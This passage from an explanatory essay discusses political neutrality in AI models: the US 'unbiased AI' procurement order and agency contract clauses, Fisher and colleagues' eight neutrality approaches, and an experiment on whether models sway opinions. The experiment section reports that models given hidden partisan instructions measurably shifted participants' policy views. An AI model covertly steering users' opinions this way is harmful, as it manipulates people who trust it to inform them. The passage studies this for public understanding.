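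The order assumes that truth and neutrality are compatible, while Hagendorff thinks they conflict. They don't conflict on most contested questions, because the disagreement is mainly about values. They might conflict on climate change, but a model that corrects climate denial seems to be doing what the truth-seeking principle requires. The rule also includes the word "intentionally", so a lean that emerges as a side effect of safety tuning may not break it.

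The order itself is not neutral, since its text in the Federal Register singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might therefore look harder for left-wing content than for right-wing content.

Agencies have since turned the order into contract terms. In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes its requirements in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy and documents summarising a model's training, risks and test results. They also need a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and they can end a contract if the seller refuses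 to fix a violation. Most of these terms require sellers to provide information rather than achieve a particular score on a political test. The guidance expires in December 2027.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a revised draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). In *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will reports that the GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must still supply documents about the principles on request.

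The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon still uses the original language. In a memo of 20 October 2026, it gave its buyers template contract terms for the "Unbiased AI Principles" and told them that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, Harper reports. So in late 2026 the order was still in force, but its requirements for a company depended partly on which agency was buying.

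### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues take a position between these two. They agree with Hagendorff that full neutrality is impossible, but they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a developer can still make a model more neutral. They describe eight ways to do this and judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of the user's control.

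| Approach | What it means | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Give related facts but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Labelled answers | Give a slanted answer and describe its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every user much the same answer | User control |
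| Reflective neutrality | Match the system to the user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| Labelled systems | Tell users which way the whole system leans | Safety, fairness |
| Diversity | Offer many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

No approach meets all five criteria, and some of the criteria are incompatible. Uniform neutrality requires a system to give roughly the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user's politics. If a conservative and a liberal both ask about gun control, the system can't satisfy both criteria.

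Even avoiding a question can suggest an opinion. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies only with the fact that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Presenting every view instead can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

Honesty and neutrality can be compatible, depending on the kind of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. If a model checks both parties' claims by the same standard, without aiming to help either, and finds more errors in one party's claims, it is neutral in procedure and aim even though the result helps the other party. Most of Hagendorff's argument about honesty concerns effects. It shows that an honest model can't be guaranteed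 to help both sides equally, but the model can still treat their claims the same way.

Hagendorff cites Fisher and colleagues and accepts that developers might approximate neutrality. That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that a harmless and honest model must lean left. If a developer can reduce a model's lean while keeping it harmless and honest, at least part of the lean was avoidable.

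### Whether a leaning harms users

Much of the concern about political leanings assumes that models change people's minds. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant chose to support or oppose four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned the participant either to decide alone or to discuss it with a model for three minutes before deciding.

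The researchers chose models whose survey answers were especially conservative or liberal on the topic. Some had hidden instructions to argue for their side, while others were instructed only to stay on the topic and behave naturally. If the survey leanings influence people in ordinary use, participants should also have moved towards the positions of the models instructed to behave naturally.

The estimated effect of the unsteered models was −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Telling a model to argue its side increased the effect by 10.6 points relative to unsteered conversations. Conservative instructions roughly doubled the odds that a participant took the conservative side, and liberal instructions reduced those odds by about a third.

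The unsteered models may have failed to persuade because they hardly took sides. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in its survey answers, compared with 60% for the steered models. A lean that appears when a model must say "support" or "oppose" may disappear when it has three minutes to discuss the arguments. The experiment is therefore reassuring about leanings that show up only in questionnaires, but less so about models whose ordinary answers are visibly slanted.

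It also can't rule out a small effect. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points at the rate implied by the paper's other results. The campaign advertisements the researchers use for comparison moved people's voting intentions by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so unsteered models could be about as persuasive as a weak advertisement. Participants had at most one short conversation on each topic and answered immediately afterwards. The effects might fade within days, or build up in people who consult the same assistant every week.

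A political lean can also do harm without persuading anyone. Conservatives who notice a slant may stop trusting a model's accurate answers about medicine or the law, and they may get worse help with their own writing. Harrison reports that more users trusted the answers when researchers told models to be neutral.

Hidden instructions had the largest measured effect on opinions, and anyone who controls a model can write them, whichever way the model leans by default. The US order's ban on undisclosed partisan judgments would apply to such instructions, but only in models the government buys.
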